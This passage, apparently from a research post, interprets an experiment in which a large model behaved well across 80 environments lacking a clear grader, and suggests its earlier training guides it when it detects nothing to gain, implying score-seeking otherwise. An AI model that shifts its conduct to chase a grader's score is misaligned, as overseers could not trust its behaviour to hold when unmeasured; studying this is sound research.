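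The large model in the 80 environments behaved well without a clear grader, so something other than pursuing a score still guided it. I think this was most likely what it had learned earlier from human text and alignment training. If so, both explanations may be partly right, with the model's earlier character guiding its behaviour when it detects nothing to gain. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with increasing amounts of training and checking whether behaviour without a grader eventually changes too.
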